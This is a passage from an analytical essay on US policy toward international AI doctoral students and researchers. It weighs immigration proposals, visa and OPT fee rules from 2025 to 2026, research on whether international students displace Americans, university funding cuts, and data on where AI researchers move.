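CSET's proposals included a visa for entrepreneurs and an end to numerical limits on green cards for graduates with in-demand skills. It also wanted Congress to write Optional Practical Training (OPT) into law. OPT lets international graduates work on a student visa. CSET cited an estimate that an Indian AI PhD graduate whose employer applied for a green card in 2019 would wait about 50 years. In Axios' *A threat to American AI talent*, Remco Zwetsloot argued that raising the limits would help more than changing how the government allocates too few green cards.

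The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, came to a similar conclusion in its *Final Report* (2021) and proposed green cards for everyone who earns a PhD in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at an accredited US university. Stanford HAI's summary of the 2021 AI Index gave the international share alongside the percentage who took US jobs, but made no recommendation.

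If 80 to 90% of international graduates stay under the existing immigration rules, easing those rules can keep at most the other 10 to 20%. With about 178 international AI graduates in 2020, that is 18 to 36 people a year. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, that more graduates will leave or fewer students will come if the rules don't change. In 2019 that was a prediction, since CSET had found no fall in stay rates.

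Advocates still make this case, sometimes with old numbers. In *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States*, Myers (2026) writes that international students earned nearly 60% of AI-related PhDs over the last decade, and calls for visas specifically for AI workers. Myers also writes that US institutions have 59% of the world's elite AI researchers. That matches the US share of NeurIPS authors in 2019, but the share had fallen well below 59% by 2022.

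### Screening and limits

The case for restricting entry has a security version and a labor-market version. In May 2020, President Trump suspended the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organizations that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. His proclamation reasoned as follows:

1. The Chinese government seeks foreign technology to modernize its military.
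2. It uses some Chinese students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, to collect intellectual property.
3. The United States should therefore keep out those with ties to the military effort.

In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in "critical fields."

The international share of AI PhDs is poor evidence for this argument because it combines all nationalities, so a Canadian graduate raises it as much as a Chinese one. The risk depends on who the individuals are and what they can access. A high stay rate does not remove it, since a person can pass on information without leaving. CSET accepted that some security concerns were legitimate but warned that broad restrictions could do more harm than good. It recommended a task force across government agencies and more use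 of public sources to track technology transfer.

The labor-market version of the argument appears in *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), a proposed rule from the Department of Homeland Security. The department wants to charge for OPT to fight fraud and protect US workers. The second aim is based on the assumption that international graduates take jobs that would otherwise go to Americans or hold down Americans' pay. Critics of universities make a similar assumption about doctoral training when they describe a surplus of PhDs. In The College Fix's *Ph.D. admissions fell 15% over past year as international applications drop*, Chance Layton of the National Association of Scholars said that employers had not yet absorbed the excess graduates of earlier years.

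### More training at home

In January 2025, White House economists published the Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, which contains the main premises of the case for expanding domestic training:

1. Demand for AI skills is growing faster than supply. Job postings for AI software work grew by 31.7% a year from 2015 to 2022, while PhDs in relevant fields grew by 2.9%.
2. People who were not US citizens earned 59% of AI-relevant PhDs in 2022, and some of them will leave. (The summary says "nearly half," which does not match the report's own data.)
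3. Some universities limit places in these programs or have more interested students than they can teach.
4. Government should therefore help universities add places and faculty, and give students financial support.

The Council did not reserve the new places for Americans, and it also recommended making immigration easier. It noted that 60% of noncitizen AI PhDs in the United States reported immigration difficulties, compared with 12% of those in other countries. The National Security Commission also combined the two approaches, proposing an education act to fund students alongside its green card plan.

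The comparison of growth rates is weak because the Council could not separate job postings by the degree required, and many of the new jobs may not need a PhD. The share is also weak evidence of a domestic shortage, because it can be high even when many Americans earn the degree, if even more international students do. CSET's finding that the number of domestic graduate students in AI-related programs had not increased since 1990 is better evidence, because that number does not depend on how many international students enroll.

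### The same share, different numbers

A hypothetical group of 250 graduates shows why the distinction matters. If 150 are international, the share is 60%. It can fall to 50% in at least three ways:

| Change | International | Domestic | Total | International share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 150 | 100 | 250 | 60% |
| 50 more domestic graduates | 150 | 150 | 300 | 50% |
| 50 fewer international graduates | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
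| 25 domestic graduates replace 25 international ones | 125 | 125 | 250 | 50% |

The country gains 50 specialists in one case, loses 50 in another and keeps the same number in the last. A government aiming for a lower share could meet its target by shrinking the field.

The main policy question is how many Americans would take the places of international students who stayed away, and the answer cannot be inferred from an international share of 60%. If 50 international students did not come, there would be 50 fewer graduates if Americans took none of their places, 25 fewer if they took half, and no fewer if they took all. Supporters of easier visas tend to assume that Americans would take almost none of the places, while people who believe that international students displace Americans assume that they would take almost all.

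PhD graduates are also a small part of the AI workforce. According to the AI Index, US universities awarded about 94,900 master's degrees in AI software-related majors in 2024 but only about 6,000 PhDs. Nonresidents earned 67% of the master's degrees. Even among the leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, only 42% have a PhD. Companies can hire people trained abroad or in other fields, and the Council of Economic Advisers notes that OpenAI has hired researchers just out of high school. A policy's effect on the AI workforce could therefore be much larger or smaller than its effect on the number of AI PhDs.

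### Do international students displace Americans?

Research on displacement covers graduate education in general, and its results are mixed. In *Do Foreign Students Crowd Out Native Students from Graduate Programs?* (2004), the economist George Borjas compared changes in foreign and native enrollment at the same universities. He found little sign of displacement for the typical native student. But universities that enrolled more foreign students tended to enroll fewer white native men, and the effect was strongest at elite institutions.

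Kevin Shih reached a more favorable conclusion in *Do International Students Crowd-Out or Cross-Subsidize Americans in Higher Education?* (2017). He used the boom and bust in international enrollment between 1995 and 2005 to separate its effect from that of other changes at universities, and found that more international students led to more domestic graduate students. He argues that international students' tuition helps pay for places for Americans. This explanation fits master's programs better than computing PhDs, where universities usually waive tuition and pay a stipend. When a department has a fixed number of stipends, an international student may well take one that an American would have received.

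Immigration can also displace Americans by lowering PhDs' pay, which could discourage Americans from starting a doctorate. In *Immigration in High-Skill Labor Markets* (2006), Borjas estimated that when immigration raises the number of doctorates in a field by 10%, the earnings of competing PhDs fall by 3 to 4%. The AI job market has been strong enough to hide such an effect. One survey in the Council's report found that AI professionals' salaries rose by 10 to 13% between 2021 and 2022, though they might have risen faster with fewer graduates.

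These studies predate the AI boom, so they give no reliable value of *d* for AI today. The number of domestic students has been flat since 1990, but this could mean either that international students filled new places that Americans did not want or that they took places that Americans would have wanted.

### Visa and work rules since 2025

Since 2025, the US government has mostly moved toward limiting international students. The State Department said in August 2025 that it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year. The government has been less consistent on Chinese students. Trump said that same month that the country would admit 600,000 of them.

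International doctoral students also face a new time limit. They could previously stay until they finished their studies, but in July 2026 the administration issued a final rule that requires government approval for stays of more than four years, according to ABC News' *Trump administration caps how long international students can stay in the US* (2026). Most PhDs take longer than that, so most new international doctoral students will have to apply for more time.

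Under the proposed OPT fee, universities would pay $70,000 for a graduate's initial period and $30,000 for any later one, or $100,000 for a graduate who uses both. *Trump Proposes $70K Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (Alonso, 2026) reports the Department of Homeland Security's argument that the benefits of reducing fraud would outweigh any harm to employers and universities. *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (Institute for Progress, 2026) argues that the fee would devastate the country's most important source of global talent. *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* (Alonso, 2026) reports that dozens of institutions objected during the comment period, saying that they could not afford the fee and that passing it on to students would be unfair. As of November 2026, the fee was still a proposal.

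The H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers, is a common next step after OPT. Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas in September 2025, and the courts have since ruled against it:

- On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin struck the fee down in a case brought by 20 states, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reports. He considered it a tax that Congress had never authorized.
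- On July 24, an appeals court refused to put his ruling on hold, according to Reuters' *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026).
- In September, Trump extended the fee to September 21, 2027 anyway, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026).
- A California judge then vacated the policies that put the fee into effect, because the agencies had not followed the required procedure, as Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* reports.

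The administration is also trying to create a similar fee through ordinary rulemaking. Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) puts the proposed amount at $103,265, with comments due by September 24, 2026. The original fee mattered less to new AI PhDs than its size suggests, because US immigration officials said in October 2025 that it did not apply to people already in the country who changed from a student visa to an H-1B without leaving.

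### Separating visa effects from funding cuts

The government has also cut the research money that pays for many PhD places. Miller and Smith, in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, describe terminated grants, slower new awards and a proposal to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Both work for the Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading research universities. They report that 55 AAU members admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for fall 2026 than for fall 2025. International applications fell by 21%, while domestic applications rose by 3%.

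Admissions depend on university budgets as well as student demand. The universities admitted fewer domestic students even though more had applied. Tighter visa rules can't explain this, since Americans don't need visas, so a lack of money is the more likely reason. The fall in international applications suggests that visas and the country's reputation among students abroad played a part, though news of funding cuts may also have deterred some applicants. The data cover all fields, so the effect on AI could be larger or smaller.

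Critics of the AAU put more weight on low international enrollment. Layton considered it the main cause, while accepting that research cuts had contributed. Marguerite Bowling of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, pointed to a fall in student visas and suggested that better job opportunities may also have drawn people away from doctorates. The rise in domestic applications makes the job-market explanation less convincing. But visa policy could reduce places for Americans indirectly, if universities lose tuition from international master's students and have less to spend on PhDs.

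Physics enrollment allows a rough comparison of the two effects. First-year graduate enrollment at PhD-granting physics departments fell by 270 students in fall 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Domestic enrollment fell by 5% (99 students) and international enrollment by 11% (about 171 students). If funding cuts reduced both groups by 5%, visas and other deterrents would account for the other six points of the international decline. This is only an estimate, because departments may not have cut both groups equally. Because domestic enrollment also fell, the international share of new physics students would have fallen only from about 44% to 42%.

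The Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026) found that visa and funding problems were both keeping students away. Universities reported fewer international applications and offers for fall 2026, with larger declines for master's programs than for doctorates. Among the institutions surveyed, 82.6% said that admitted students had faced longer visa processing, 74.4% said that these students worried about their visa status or deportation, and 43% cited funding problems as a reason students turned down offers. These are percentages of institutions, not students, so a university with one worried student may count the same as one with hundreds. They are better evidence of how widespread each problem is among universities than of how many students it kept away.

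Some of the effects began before 2026. AAU counted a 12% fall in international graduate enrollment, including master's students, in fall 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Foreign Enrollment at US Colleges Sinks, First Time in Years* (2026) gives a fall of 6%, based on National Student Clearinghouse data. AAU points out that many of the new policies came after universities had chosen that year's students, so neither figure captures the full effect.

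A university with enough money can offset some of the losses. Smith's *U of A grows doctoral admissions, talent* reports that the University of Arizona kept its total PhD admissions steady for fall 2026 and admitted more domestic students. That resembles the last row of the hypothetical table. One university is weak evidence for the whole country, but it suggests that *d* depends partly on funding. If the number of nonresident graduates falls, as the AI Index predicts, the effect on the size of the field will depend on how many places universities can fund for Americans.

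### Researchers moving to the United States

The decline may extend beyond students. The AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Its chart shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), which fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These are 12-month rolling averages, so 26.0 is probably a monthly figure, or about 300 people a year. The 89% may also describe net flow, in which case some of the drop could come from more people leaving.

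The United States still gains more of these researchers than it loses, according to data from Zeki, a company that identifies AI talent only outside China. The data are therefore a poor guide to movement between the United States and China. Zeki also finds people through their research, data and models, so it probably misses most students who arrive to start a PhD.

Counts of conference authors do include China. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang sampled more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025 and found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. Their figures for 2022 are 27% for China and 46% for the United States, close to the earlier NeurIPS count. The United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers, while China had a net loss of 1,729. But the share of researchers with a first degree from China who work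 in China rose from 57% to 69%. Ma and Yang attribute this to China's growing AI industry and to US visa restrictions.

Analysts use such data to judge which country is likely to lead in AI. Ma and Yang treat talent as a measurable input and describe competition over AI models as essentially a competition for researchers. The Council of Economic Advisers combined PhD counts with data on where conference authors move to estimate how many researchers each country ends up with. It found that the numbers of people with AI-relevant PhDs who leave and enter the United States after the degree are nearly equal. Forecasting AI progress from the number of researchers would also require knowing how much each additional researcher contributes. The number of researchers alone is a poor guide to output. In 2025, more NeurIPS authors worked in China than in the United States, but the AI Index counted 50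 notable AI models from the United States and 30 from China.
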